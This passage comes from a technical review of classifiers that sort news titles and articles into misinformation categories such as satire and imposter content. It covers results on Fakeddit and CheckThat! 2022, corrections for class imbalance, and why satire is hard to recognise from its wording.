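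The nine-point gain recurs in later work. Alonso-Bartolome and Segura-Bedmar scored 0.78 with BERT and 0.87 with their text-and-image CNN. Mukherjee and Ghosh used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, to describe each picture in words, then appended the description to the title. This raised RoBERTa's six-way accuracy from 0.788 to 0.880. Their classifier processes only words, but it is not text-only in the sense used here because the description carries information from the image. Their headline figure of 92.5% is for an easier task with fewer categories, so it is not comparable with these numbers.

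Even with images, the best model by Nakamura and colleagues misclassified 55.7% of imposter content and 32.8% of satire, compared with 17.9% of true posts, 17.8% of false connection, 16.9% of misleading content and 3.3% of manipulated content. The model often mislabeled posts as true, which they attribute to the large number of true posts in the training data. One example is a satirical title about a NASCAR race that stops to let a family of ducks pass, which is quite believable and similar to stories in real newspapers.

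Another error they cite has more to do with Reddit's forums than with deception. The model labelled a title about Britain getting tied down in the Boer War as false connection instead of misleading content. The post presumably came from the forum for propaganda posters, but the false connection category includes a forum where people give historical pictures joke captions, and a title about an old war could easily have come from there.

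In the study by Alonso-Bartolome and Segura-Bedmar, satire scored 0.61 with BERT, which used only text, and 0.77 with a model that also used images, while imposter content fell from 0.38 to 0.32. These differences do not isolate the effect of images, because the two models also process text differently. The image model uses a CNN for text, and text-only CNNs scored between 0.13 and 0.26 on imposter content and no more than 0.48 on satire. Compared with those, the model with images gained at least 0.06 on imposter content and at least 0.29 on satire. The results therefore do not support the study's conclusion that images help little in identifying imposter content. A fair test would add images to BERT and leave everything else unchanged, but the study did not include one.

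Their perfect score for manipulated content also calls for caution. They suggest that the network detects the editing, but its image half has only two convolutional layers, and larger networks in other studies get only 96% or 97% of these posts right. The originals come from posts and the edited versions from comments, so the files may differ systematically in size or compression. If so, the network could tell them apart without detecting any editing, but nobody appears to have checked this.

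Three newer models use stronger components and report results for each category. MIAN, the model in *Multimodal Inverse Attention Network with Intrinsic Discriminant Feature Exploitation*, gives extra weight to parts of the title and image that do not fit together. The model by Saad Eldien and colleagues sets the relative weight of the title and image for each post. The model by Norabid and colleagues combines the original text and image vectors with processed versions of both. The next table compares the models' recall, the share of each category that they found. It assumes that MIAN's "accuracy" for a category means recall, and it renames Norabid and colleagues' categories using the probable key to Fakeddit's label numbers.

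| Model with title and image | True | Manipulated | Misleading | False connection | Satire | Imposter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nakamura and colleagues, 2019 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Alonso-Bartolome and Segura-Bedmar, 2021 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| MIAN, 2025 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Saad Eldien and colleagues, 2026 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
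| Norabid and colleagues, 2026 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

The text-only models of 2021 did worst on imposter content and next worst on satire, but this is no longer true of every model that uses images. MIAN and the model by Saad Eldien and colleagues both find most of the satire and more than three-quarters of the imposter content. MIAN does worst on misleading content, and the other model does worst on false connection. The reason for the improvement is less clear. Better text models, better image models and different samples of the data could each have contributed, and neither paper gives scores by category for the title alone.

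Saad Eldien and colleagues tried to find out how much the title and the image each mattered. Their model multiplies the title's vector by one weight and the image's vector by another, and the two weights add up to one. The average weight for the title was 0.62 in imposter content and 0.61 in satire, against 0.49 in manipulated content. They take this as a sign that the model relies mainly on the words for imposter content and satire. The order makes sense, but the image can have more influence despite a smaller weight if the numbers in its vector are larger. Scores for each category with the title or the image removed would be better evidence.

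On the same 20% sample, their full model had an F1 of 0.860 for satire and 0.783 for imposter content. Its reported macro F1 is 0.854, though the six listed scores average 0.849. The image alone gave 0.700. On Fakeddit's official test set, the full model reached 0.838, and a simpler version that joins the two vectors end to end reached 0.820. As with other work on Fakeddit, some scores may be listed under the wrong category names. Manipulated content is one of the two largest categories in their data, as it should be, but the names of the smaller categories are less certain.

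Norabid and colleagues score far lower on the two hardest categories, with an overall accuracy of 0.78. Under the probable key, their F1 scores are 0.87 for manipulated content, 0.81 for true posts, 0.73 for misleading content, 0.68 for false connection, 0.49 for satire and 0.29 for imposter content. They trained on only 16,000 posts, 337 of them by bots, so their results are weak evidence of what is possible with the whole dataset.

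The improvement Norabid and colleagues emphasise, a rise in F1 from 0.21 to 0.29 for what is probably imposter content, is also smaller than it sounds. Of the 72 such posts in the test data, the new model found about 17, and the version they compare it with found about 15. Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms, which fell from about 56 to about 28. The new model also found fewer of the 239 satirical posts, about 81 compared with about 127, and the F1 for satire fell from 0.58 to 0.49. They did not repeat the experiment with other splits of the data or test for statistical significance, so some of these differences may be chance. Joining the original text and image vectors without further processing gave the same overall accuracy of 0.78.

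### Scores on full articles

*Overview of the CLEF-2022 CheckThat! Lab* (Köhler, Shahi and colleagues, 2022) describes the results of a competition, part of a series on automatic fact-checking, in which teams classified whole news articles from their titles and text. The teams sorted articles into four categories, based on whether the main claim was true, false, partially false or "other", which meant disputed or unproven. There was no separate category for satire or impersonated sources.

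The labels came from professional fact-checkers, who had investigated a claim in each article. Fact-checkers mostly write about false claims, so the organisers added articles that the fact-checkers had cited as evidence, and counted these as true. Teams developed their programs on 1,264 English articles, and the organisers tested the programs on 612 new ones. The winning team, iCompass, used one BERT model for the title and another for the body. The organisers also trained a standard BERT model as a baseline.

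| Category | Articles for development | Test articles | F1, iCompass | F1, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 578 | 315 | 0.721 | 0.701 |
| True | 211 | 210 | 0.383 | 0.244 |
| Partially false | 358 | 56 | 0.173 | 0.157 |
| Other | 117 | 31 | 0.080 | 0.144 |

The winner, iCompass, had a macro F1 of 0.339, compared with 0.312 for the baseline and 0.271 for the median team. It classified 54.7% of the articles correctly, while labeling every article false would have scored 51.5%. Of the 25 teams, 13 did not identify a single "other" article. That category was small, but it also depends more than the rest on information outside the article. A claim belongs there if fact-checkers lacked the evidence to settle it, and an author can write about an unproven claim with complete confidence.

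In a second version of the task, teams trained on English articles and classified German ones. The best macro F1 was 0.290, from a team that translated the German articles into English and shortened them before classifying them. (The overview's abstract gives 0.242, which is the baseline's score.)

Some of the errors come from the data. Pritzkau, Blanc and colleagues (2022), in *NLytics at CheckThat! 2022*, found that the development articles included identical texts labeled "true" in one place and "false" in another. No text-only classifier can get both copies right. After they removed these and other duplicates, 1,096 of the 1,264 articles were left.

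Article length was another problem because BERT cannot process more than 512 tokens at once. Pritzkau and colleagues found that more than half of their training articles were longer. They switched to Longformer, a related network that can process 4,096 tokens, and report that this improved their results significantly. Köhler and colleagues write that only one article exceeded their baseline's limit, which is hard to reconcile with that finding. The baseline probably received only the beginning of many articles, but it still scored higher than 21 of the 25 teams, including Pritzkau and colleagues, who scored 0.308.

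The best macro F1 on these articles is about half of what BERT achieved on Fakeddit's titles, although the articles are many times longer and there are four categories instead of six. One reason is that Fakeddit has almost 700 times as many training items. But about half of the teams used additional data, and one that compared results with and without it found no improvement. The source of the labels probably matters more because, as in LIAR, the labels depend on what fact-checkers found out about a claim, which the wording may not reveal.

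## How class frequency changes what the classifier predicts

When a title could be either satire or true news, a classifier trained on far more true posts than satirical ones will usually label it true. This is a sensible guess, because most such titles are true, but the classifier misses a lot of satire as a result. Class frequency explains part of the low recall for satire and imposter content. Several standard techniques can correct for it, but they usually produce more false alarms.

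### Why a rare category needs stronger evidence

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a text belongs to a class:

P(class | text) = P(text | class) × P(class) / P(text)

P(text | class) is the probability that an item from that class has this particular text, and P(class) is the class frequency. P(text) is the same for every class, so the ranking of the classes depends only on P(text | class) × P(class).

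Norabid and colleagues' sample of 20,000 Fakeddit posts shows how much the second factor matters. The last column is the number of true posts divided by the number of posts in each category. The category names come from the probable key to the label numbers.

| Category | Posts | Share | How many times likelier the text must be than under "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 7,941 | 39.7% | 1 |
| Manipulated content | 5,881 | 29.4% | 1.4 |
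| False connection | 3,805 | 19.0% | 2.1 |
| Satire | 1,215 | 6.1% | 6.5 |
| Misleading content | 749 | 3.7% | 10.6 |
| Imposter content | 409 | 2.0% | 19.4 |

Suppose a headline's wording is three times as likely to appear in a satirical post as in a true one, but true posts are 6.5 times as common as satire. If these are the only two possibilities, the probability that the headline is satire is 3 / (3 + 6.5), or about 32%, so a classifier should answer "true" to make as few errors as possible.

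Cross-entropy training leads a neural network to much the same result as combining P(text | class) and P(class), though the network does not calculate the two separately. If every title were blank, the network would minimise its average loss by giving each category a probability equal to its share of the training data: 0.40 for true, 0.06 for satire and 0.02 for imposter content. The words in a title raise or lower these probabilities. On the scale of the six scores, satire starts 1.9 points (ln 6.5) behind true, and imposter content starts 3.0 points behind.

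This produces low recall but not necessarily low precision. With two classes and accurate probabilities, the classifier labels a headline "satire" only when satire is more likely than not, so on average at least half of those labels are right. But recall falls to zero if no headline is distinctive enough to overcome the difference in frequency.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose a network reduces each title to one number, and that in every category this number follows a bell curve with the same spread. The centre of the curve for true posts is two standard deviations from the centre for the other category. A classifier that applies Bayes' rule to separate that category from true posts would get these results:

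| Frequency of the other category | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Same as true posts | 84% | 84% |
| 6.5 times rarer (satire) | 52% | 75% |
| 19.4 times rarer (imposter content) | 31% | 71% |

The texts are equally distinctive in all three rows, and only the frequency differs.

### How much frequency explains on Fakeddit

Imposter content is the rarest category and has the lowest recall, and Alonso-Bartolome and Segura-Bedmar conclude that BERT generally predicts a category better the more training items it has. Nakamura and colleagues attribute the many posts wrongly labelled true to the size of the "true" category. These errors are weaker evidence for an effect of class frequency because satire imitates real news, so many satirical headlines would be labelled true even if the two categories were equally common.

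BERT found a larger share of the misleading content than its rarity would suggest. Misleading content makes up 3% of the full dataset, about the same as imposter content, but BERT found 70% of it and only 28% of the imposter content. Recall was also lower for satire (53%), which makes up 5% of the dataset, and for false connection (64%), which is about five times as common as misleading content.

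With the class shares in the full dataset, the bell-curve example predicts a recall of 46% for satire and 36% for imposter content. That gap is 10 points, while the gap in BERT's results was 25, so frequency accounts for less than half of the difference on this very simplified model.

Classifiers trained on the same data can also differ widely in recall. Norabid and colleagues trained several versions of their model on the same posts. Two versions had the same accuracy, 0.78, but one found 34% of the satire with a precision of 0.85, and the other found 67% with a precision of 0.58. The class frequencies were identical, so the difference must come from the model's design or chance in training.

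A rare category also gives the network fewer examples to learn from, an effect that Bayes' rule does not describe. Norabid and colleagues had only a few hundred imposter posts for training, whereas the full training set has about 26,000 of them. Across the six versions for which they report scores by category, precision on what is probably imposter content was between 0.20 and 0.38, so most posts given this label belonged to other categories. A cautious classifier that knew the category well would rarely use the label and would usually be right when it did. These networks had therefore probably not learned to recognise bot posts, and correcting for frequency wouldn't fix that.

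A direct test would be to train one network on equal numbers of posts from all six categories and see which remained hard to classify. Chhetri and colleagues balanced their two groups, so frequency can't explain confusion between those groups. But they left out true posts, the category that satire most resembles.

Class frequency therefore explains why the classifier favors more common categories in close cases, and probably some of the gap between satire and imposter content. It can't explain why satire is harder to identify than misleading content, which is rarer. That difference must come from the texts or their labels.

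### Correcting for frequency

#### Class weights

The simplest remedy is to multiply the loss on each training item by a weight that is larger for rarer categories. *CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), which describes a system for judging how clearly politicians answer questions, gives the usual formula:

w = N / (K × n)

The weight w for a category is N / (K × n), where N is the total number of items, K is the number of categories and n is the number of items in that category. For the 20,000 Fakeddit posts, the weight is 20,000 / (6 × 7,941) = 0.42 for true posts, 2.74 for satire and 8.15 for imposter content. The same error therefore adds about 19 times as much to the training loss on an imposter post as on a true one. Each category has the same total weight, because n × w equals N / K however large n is. In practice, researchers calculate the weights from the training items alone.

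In the ideal case, the weights cancel P(class), and the classifier chooses the category that makes the text most likely. In the bell-curve example, recall rises to 84% for both satire and imposter content. But precision falls from 75% to 45% for satire and from 71% to 21% for imposter content, because true posts are so common that mislabeling even a small share of them produces many false alarms.

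F1 falls too, from 0.62 to 0.58 for satire and from 0.44 to 0.34 for imposter content. A weaker correction, which requires a text to be three times more likely under satire instead of 6.5 times, would raise the F1 for satire to 0.65. Full class weights are therefore a poor choice for a high F1, but they may suit a system in which a person reviews every flagged item.

Weights can also lose their effect during training. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell photographs of cats from those of dogs, with weights that favoured one class by up to 256 to 1. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how often a network answered "dog". After 1,000 passes through the data, networks with very different weights gave similar answers. The effect of the weights also faded when Byrd and Lipton trained BERT to recognise whether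 two sentences mean the same thing. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated some of these experiments and reached the same conclusion.

Weights matter when a network has to accept an error on one training item to avoid an error on another. A large network can eventually classify every training item correctly, so this trade-off disappears and the weights lose influence. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, restored some of the effect.

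The problem is probably smaller for BERT on Fakeddit. Alonso-Bartolome and Segura-Bedmar stopped training after two passes through the data, and some of the short titles could belong to more than one category, so a network can't easily classify them all correctly.

#### Resampling and SMOTE

Researchers can also change the data instead of the loss. Oversampling repeats items from rare categories, and undersampling removes items from common ones. Repeating every bot post 19 times has roughly the same effect as giving it 19 times the weight, but the network still trains on only the same 409 titles. Undersampling every category to 409 posts would leave 2,454 of the 20,000 posts and discard most of the information about true posts.

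SMOTE (synthetic minority over-sampling technique) creates new items. It represents each item as a list of numbers, picks an item x from a rare category, and finds its nearest neighbours in the same category, often five. It then chooses one neighbour x′ and places a new item at a random point on the line between the two:

new item = x + λ(x′ − x), where λ is a random number between 0 and 1

Interpolating between examples makes sense for measurements such as height and weight, since values between those of two people usually describe another plausible person. It is harder to justify for text, because a point between the vectors of two satirical headlines may not correspond to any headline someone could write. If the numbers are only integers that identify words, the result is meaningless, because word 500 is halfway between word 200 and word 800 but may be unrelated to either.

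#### Focal loss

Focal loss reduces the influence of items that the network already classifies well. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, developed it for finding objects in photographs, where a program may examine 100,000 locations in an image and find objects in only a few. Each empty location adds very little loss, but together they can outweigh the objects. The formula is

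FL = −(1 − p)^γ log p

where p is the probability that the network gives the correct label. With γ = 0 this is ordinary cross-entropy. Lin and colleagues got the best results with γ = 2. An item with p = 0.9 then has its loss divided by 100, while an item with p = 0.1 keeps 81% of its loss.

The formula contains no class frequencies, so it helps a rare category only to the extent that its items are hard for the network to classify. Researchers therefore often add class weights, as Lin and colleagues did. *MOMENTA* (2026), a misinformation detector that uses text and images, also does this.

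Focal loss has a disadvantage when a dataset's labels are unreliable. A robust loss limits the influence of items with large errors, and Lin and colleagues note that focal loss does the opposite. If a joke appears in one of Fakeddit's "true" forums and the network correctly classifies it as satire, p is low and the item keeps nearly all of its loss, so training concentrates on a wrong label.

#### Logit adjustment

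Logit adjustment corrects the scores directly. ("Logit" is another name for the score that goes into the softmax function.) Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, describe a version that needs no retraining:

adjusted score = score − τ × log(class frequency)

With τ = 1, this divides each class's probability by its frequency. In the Fakeddit sample, the adjustment adds 0.92 to the score for "true", 2.80 to the score for satire and 3.89 to the score for imposter content. Without the adjustment, the classifier would label a headline "true" if it scored 2.0 for true, 0.9 for satire and −1.5 for imposter content. The adjusted scores are 2.92, 3.70 and 2.39, so the label changes to satire.

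A second version adds τ × log(class frequency) to the network's scores during training, but not when the network makes predictions. To keep the loss low, the network has to produce higher scores for rare categories before the term is added. Menon and colleagues expect this to work better than class weights when a network can fit all its training data, because it requires a wider margin between a rare category and a common one. They warn against using both versions together because that would correct for frequency twice.

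The tests of logit adjustment used images and measured balanced error, which is the share of each class that the classifier gets wrong, averaged over the classes. In one set of small photographs, where the most common of ten classes had 100 times as many items as the rarest, adjustment after training reduced this error from 27.2% to 22.6%, and to 19.1% with the best value of τ. On iNaturalist, a much larger set of photographs of plants and animals, the error fell from 38.7% to 34.0%. Balanced error equals one minus the average recall, so it does not measure precision, which this kind of correction tends to lower.

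How much to adjust is also uncertain. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) argues that the class frequencies built into a trained network can differ from those in its training data, and estimates the built-in frequencies from the network's predictions. *AutoTail-BSFGM* (2026), on classifying Chinese academic texts, corrects only the rarer classes, and only if the imbalance is large enough.

### Tests on misinformation

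Li, Chun and Geller (2024), in *Enhanced Multi-Class Detection of Fake News*, compared several of these remedies on 1,263 articles. The collection is almost the same as the development data for the 2022 CheckThat! competition and has the same four categories: false, partially false, true and "other". The researchers trained a CNN on the titles and texts and evaluated it both on a single split into training and test data and with ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the articles into ten parts, tests on each part once, and averages the results.

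| Correction | F1, single split | F1, cross-validation | Accuracy, cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Class weights | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| SMOTE | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| SMOTE and undersampling | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

Class weights did best in cross-validation, and undersampling made results worse, as one might expect with so few articles. SMOTE did almost as well as the weights, but the paper does not specify which numbers SMOTE interpolated. The CNN learned its own word vectors during training, so SMOTE may have interpolated the integers that identify the words.

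BERT models got worse with class weights. One version's F1 fell from 0.46 to 0.38, and that of a CNN using BERT's vectors fell from 0.41 to 0.32. Li and colleagues suggest that BERT may be more sensitive to changes in the class distribution, or that the weights caused overfitting. But they tested these models on only one split. The uncorrected CNN scored 0.34 on that split and 0.51 in cross-validation, so a drop of eight or nine points on a single split is weak evidence that class weights hurt these models.

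The averages also don't show how well the rare categories were classified. In almost all of the reported results, recall equals accuracy, as it does when each category is weighted by its frequency. F1 was probably averaged in the same way, so "false" articles count about five times as much as "other" ones. The rise from 0.51 to 0.58 doesn't show that the CNN became better at finding the rarest category.

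The articles may also be a problem, because the competition's data contained many duplicates. If Li and colleagues kept these, cross-validation would sometimes have tested the CNN on an article that was also in its training data.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, on 100 articles from each category. Its accuracy fell from 58% to 49%. It correctly labeled 87% of the false articles, 3% of the true ones and none of the "other" ones, so equal numbers of training examples did not prevent one label from dominating its predictions.

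Newer studies also report mixed results. *MythTriage* (2025) trained DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, to detect myths about opioid addiction in online videos. For one myth, it compared ordinary training against oversampling, class weights and extra examples written by a language model. Ordinary training had the highest macro F1 (0.622), while the extra examples gave the highest accuracy (0.816).

*An Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Transformer Framework for Health Misinformation Verification* (2026) had less success with DeBERTa, which gave every test item the same label. Neither class weights nor paraphrasing claims to double the number of training examples labelled true and misleading fixed this. Paraphrasing probably failed because it adds little information about what other misleading claims look like.

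Outside misinformation, *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) classified reports of political violence and gave hijackings about 136 times the weight of bombings. Performance was still worse on rare types of attack, which the study attributes mainly to a lack of data rather than the choice of loss function.

Two papers report better results with focal loss. *When in Doubt, Consult* (2025) reports that focal loss with class weights raised macro F1 by three to five points when sorting sexist posts into subcategories, including rare ones such as backhanded compliments. In *FakeZero* (2025), a detector for posts on Facebook and X, focal loss improved accuracy more than any other technique tested. But 64% of those posts were misinformation and 36% were reliable, a much milder imbalance than the one between true posts and satire on Fakeddit.

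These studies differ in their data, models and measures, so they do not show which remedy is best, but their results fit the distinction between the two effects of rarity. Weights and adjusted scores can make a network predict a rare label more often, but they add no examples to help it learn when that label is correct.

### When the frequencies change after training

A classifier's precision also depends on how common each category is where people use it. If π is the frequency of satire, precision is

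π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false alarm rate)

where the false alarm rate is the share of other items that the classifier wrongly calls satire. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) uses this formula to show why precision collapses when an event is rare.

A classifier might correctly flag 90% of satire and wrongly flag 10% of everything else. Among 1,000 items of which half are satire, it correctly flags 450 and wrongly flags 50, so its precision is 90%. If only 60 of the 1,000 items are satire, about the share in Fakeddit, it correctly flags 54 and wrongly flags 94. Its precision falls to 36%, although its accuracy is still 90%. To keep a precision of 90%, it could wrongly flag only about 0.6% of the items that aren't satire.

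*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) reports a classifier that wrongly flagged 0.82% of legitimate messages as spam. At that rate, its precision would still be 86% if only 5% of messages were spam. Spam may be easier to detect than satire, which imitates the real news that a classifier has to distinguish it from.

Researchers often don't know how common each class will be among the articles a classifier has to label. Satire's 5% or 6% share of Fakeddit depends on which forums Nakamura and colleagues chose and how many posts those forums had. *A Comprehensive Survey on Imbalanced Data Learning* (2025) cites BanFakeNews, a collection of about 50,000 Bengali articles, of which 1,299 (2.6%) are fake. The survey attributes such low numbers partly to the time it takes to label fake news by hand, so this share may not match what readers encounter either.

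If the new frequencies are known, Bayes' rule can correct for them. The program multiplies each probability by the new frequency of the class, divides it by the old one, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose a classifier learned from equal numbers of satirical and other items and gives a headline an 80% probability of being satire. In a news feed with 6% satire, the corrected probability is

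(0.8 × 0.06 / 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.06 / 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.94 / 0.5) = 0.20

and the better answer is "not satire". The correction assumes that the original probabilities were accurate and that only the frequencies have changed. Satire in the new feed would have to read like satire in the training data, and the same goes for everything else.

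## Why satire is hard to recognise from its wording

Satirical news copies the form of real news, and readers recognise it mainly by comparing its claims with what they know about the world. A classifier trained on labelled texts often relies on features that happen to be common in its satirical training examples, such as long quotations or the habits of one publisher. Such a classifier can perform very well on new articles from the same publishers but much worse on articles from others.

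### What makes a news text satirical

*Automatic Satire Detection* (Burfoot and Baldwin, 2009) defines a satirical article as one that "deliberately exposes real-world individuals, organisations and events to ridicule". In one of its examples, Ben Bernanke, then head of the US central bank, lets slip on a talk show that Mervyn King, then governor of the Bank of England, enjoys wearing women's clothing, and the headline calls King a queen. The sentences are ordinary newswire prose, but to get the joke a reader has to know that central bankers do not gossip about each other on television and notice the pun on King's surname.

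Rubin, Conroy and colleagues (2016), in *Fake News or Truth?*, add that satirical news usually exaggerates a real subject until it becomes absurd, and criticises something in the process. They regard satire as deception that the author wants at least some readers to see through. Whether readers do so can depend on their opinions as well as their knowledge. Rubin and colleagues cite LaMarre, Landreville and Beam (2009), who studied viewers of The Colbert Report, a satirical television show whose host played a conservative commentator. Conservative viewers tended to think he meant what he said, while liberal viewers tended to recognise the satire.

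Sometimes the joke in a satirical article depends on a single clause. *Adversarial Training for Satire Detection* (McHardy, Adel and Klinger, 2019) includes a translated German item about a settlement between YouTube and Gema, which collects royalties for musicians. According to the item, every music video may be shown in Germany again as long as the audio is removed. None of the words is unusual for a report on a copyright dispute. The item is funny only because a music video without music is pointless.

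### Absurd satire and absurd news

Fakeddit's satire category includes the title "nascar race stops to wait for family of ducks to pass", which the best model by Nakamura and colleagues labelled true. After the preprocessing described earlier, a text-only classifier would receive roughly seven words (nascar, race, stop, wait, family, duck, pass), all common in sports reports or local news. The event is also possible, since officials do slow or stop races when something is on the track. The humour lies in the contrast between a loud, fast sport and the courtesy of waiting for ducks. One of Fakeddit's "true" forums, upliftingnews, collects heart-warming stories, and a real report of this kind would fit there.

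On nottheonion, another "true" forum, users post real stories whose headlines sound as if The Onion had invented them. A classifier that learned to treat absurdity as a sign of satire would misclassify many of these posts.

Even without such a forum, absurdity would be weaker evidence of satire than it seems. True posts so outnumber satirical ones that, even if only a small share of them were absurd, there could be about as many absurd true titles as satirical ones.

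Forum labels also make satire harder to recognise from its wording. Fakeddit labels the title about a police department with a surplus aircraft carrier as true and the one about ducks as satire, though someone who saw only the two titles might well guess the opposite.

### Telling satire from real news

Burfoot and Baldwin introduced satire detection as a task for computers, using 4,000 newswire articles and 233 satirical ones. To keep the subjects similar, they picked a person, institution or event from a newswire article and searched satire sites for the same name. They then removed formatting quirks and references to the source by hand, because these would have revealed which articles were satire. They trained a support vector machine on 2,505 newswire and 133 satirical articles, and tested it on the remaining 1,495 newswire and 100 satirical ones.

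The program received the words of each article without their order. In one version all words had equal weight. In another, the weight depended on how differently a word was distributed between the two classes:

weight = |F⁻¹(s) − F⁻¹(t)|

Here s is the share of satirical articles that contain the word, t is the share of true articles that do, and F⁻¹ converts a share into a position on a bell curve. A word that appears in 16% of satirical articles and 2% of true ones gets a weight of 1.06, while a word that appears in 50% of satirical articles and 36% of true ones gets only 0.36. The difference is 14 percentage points in both cases, but the rarer word gets more weight because it is stronger evidence of the class.

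Burfoot and Baldwin also tried adding cues that they expected to mark satire. The lexical cues were headline words, profanity and slang. Another cue, which they call validity, was the number of web pages that mention all the people and organisations in an article together. They expected this number to be low for satire, which tends to put well-known people in unlikely combinations or invent organisations such as a "Hitler Commemoration Institute".

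| Features | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, equal weights | 0.943 | 0.500 | 0.654 |
| Words, weighted by class difference | 0.944 | 0.670 | 0.784 |
| Weighted words, headline, profanity and slang | 0.957 | 0.660 | 0.781 |
| Weighted words and validity | 0.945 | 0.690 | 0.798 |

Improving the weights led to 17 more of the 100 satirical articles being detected, while adding the validity cue led to only two more, which was not a statistically significant difference. The validity cue needs a search engine, so the best result from text alone is 0.784.

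Precision was high throughout, but even the best version missed 31 of the 100 satirical articles. Burfoot and Baldwin found that the missed articles tended to be subtle and to require detailed knowledge of the people in them. They write that a human reader would recognise most of the satire immediately from the headline. Giving the program the headline words separately, along with the slang and profanity cues, did not help it recognise satire this way.

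Rubin and colleagues relied more on the structure of satirical articles. They matched 120 articles from The Onion and The Beaverton, a Canadian satire site, with 120 real ones on similar subjects from The New York Times and the Toronto Star, and later added 120 articles from other sources. A linguist compared the pairs and noticed that satirical articles often end with a punchline, where a real report would put its least important details. Quotations in satire also tend to be longer and more complicated. One quotation in an Onion story about anthropologists is three times as long as its counterpart in The New York Times.

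The researchers turned these observations into five cues and added each to a support vector machine that used words and word pairs. They trained it on 270 articles and tested it on 90, half of them satirical. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| Cue added | What the program measures | Satire found (of 45) | Real news wrongly flagged (of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Words and word pairs only | 39 | 11 |
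| Absurdity | Whether the last sentence names only people or places that are new to the article | 40 | 7 |
| Humour | Whether the last sentence is the one least related to the first | 39 | 10 |
| Negative affect | Frequency of words for negative emotions | 38 | 9 |
| Grammar | Frequency of pronouns, prepositions, conjunctions, adjectives and adverbs | 37 | 3 |
| Punctuation | Frequency of punctuation marks | 37 | 3 |

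Rubin and colleagues recommend combining absurdity, grammar and punctuation cues. This combination found 38 satirical articles and wrongly flagged four real ones, with an F1 of 0.87, compared with 0.82 for the words alone. The cues reduced false alarms but found little more satire, and with so few test articles, some of the differences may be chance. Counting commas worked about as well as looking for an absurd ending. Slang and profanity did not help, although they were common in the satirical articles.

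Almost none of this applies to Fakeddit. An eight-word title has no final sentence. The preprocessing by Alonso-Bartolome and Segura-Bedmar also removes two of the most useful cues before the network receives the text, because it deletes all punctuation and most pronouns, prepositions and conjunctions.

### Telling satire from deceptive fake news

Satire and deceptive fake news are both untrue, so checking their claims does not help to tell them apart. They differ in whether the author wanted readers to believe the story. Levi, Hosseini and colleagues (2019) explain in *Identifying Nuances in Fake News vs. Satire* that Facebook reduced the reach of stories marked as fake but not of those marked as satire, which gave publishers of fake news a reason to pose as satirists.

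*Fake News vs Satire* (Golbeck, Mauriello and colleagues, 2018) presents a dataset of 283 fake and 203 satirical stories built for this task. All are about American politics and appeared between January 2016 and October 2017, so a story's subject reveals less about whether it is fake or satirical. No website contributed more than five stories, which makes it harder for a classifier to rely on a publisher's style. For every fake story, the researchers found an article that refuted it. A second researcher reviewed each item. The reviewers agreed on 84.3% of labels (kappa 0.686), and the team removed all stories that seemed borderline.

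A naive Bayes classifier, which applies Bayes' rule to word counts and assumes that words occur independently, classified 79.1% of the stories correctly. Labelling every story fake would have been right 58% of the time. The classifier identified about 155 of the 203 satirical stories and mislabelled about 54 fake stories as satire, for an F1 of 0.75 on satire and 0.82 on fake news.

Some of that success may come from differences in content. Among the fake stories, 27% combined a conspiracy theory with extreme criticism of a person or group, compared with 9% of the satirical ones. The method would probably also work less well in practice, since the dataset excludes the hardest cases. Golbeck and colleagues found that many fake news sites carried a satire disclaimer at the bottom of the page even though their articles contained no satire.

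Levi and colleagues trained BERT on the same stories and compared what it could do with different parts of each one:

| Text that BERT received | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| Body | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Headline and body | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

These figures appear to be for satire. If so, the headline was almost useless for recognising it. A program that labelled every story satire would have a precision of 0.42, perfect recall and an F1 of 0.59. BERT had fewer than 500 stories to learn from, which may have been too few, but the result suggests that datasets consisting only of titles may be inadequate for detecting satire.

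Levi and colleagues also measured properties such as how closely neighbouring sentences are related. Satire had more first-person singular pronouns, possibly because of its invented quotations, while neighbouring sentences in fake news were more alike in content. They report an F1 of 0.74 for a classifier based on these properties, compared with 0.67 for their reconstruction of the naive Bayes classifier, which uses word counts. However, the printed precision and recall are 0.72 and 0.66, and an F1 score cannot exceed their ordinary average of 0.69. Either one of the figures is wrong or they use different averages, and the advantage over word counts may be as small as two points.

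Chhetri and colleagues used far more data. Their set had 20,000 titles from Fakeddit, half of them satirical and all longer than 50 characters. In five-fold cross-validation, MiniLM, a compact relative of BERT, was the most accurate of their ten networks at 87.6%, with a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.87 on satire. RoBERTa-base reached 87.4% and BERT-base 87.2%. RoBERTa's accuracy varied by about two points between folds, so these results don't reliably rank the top three.

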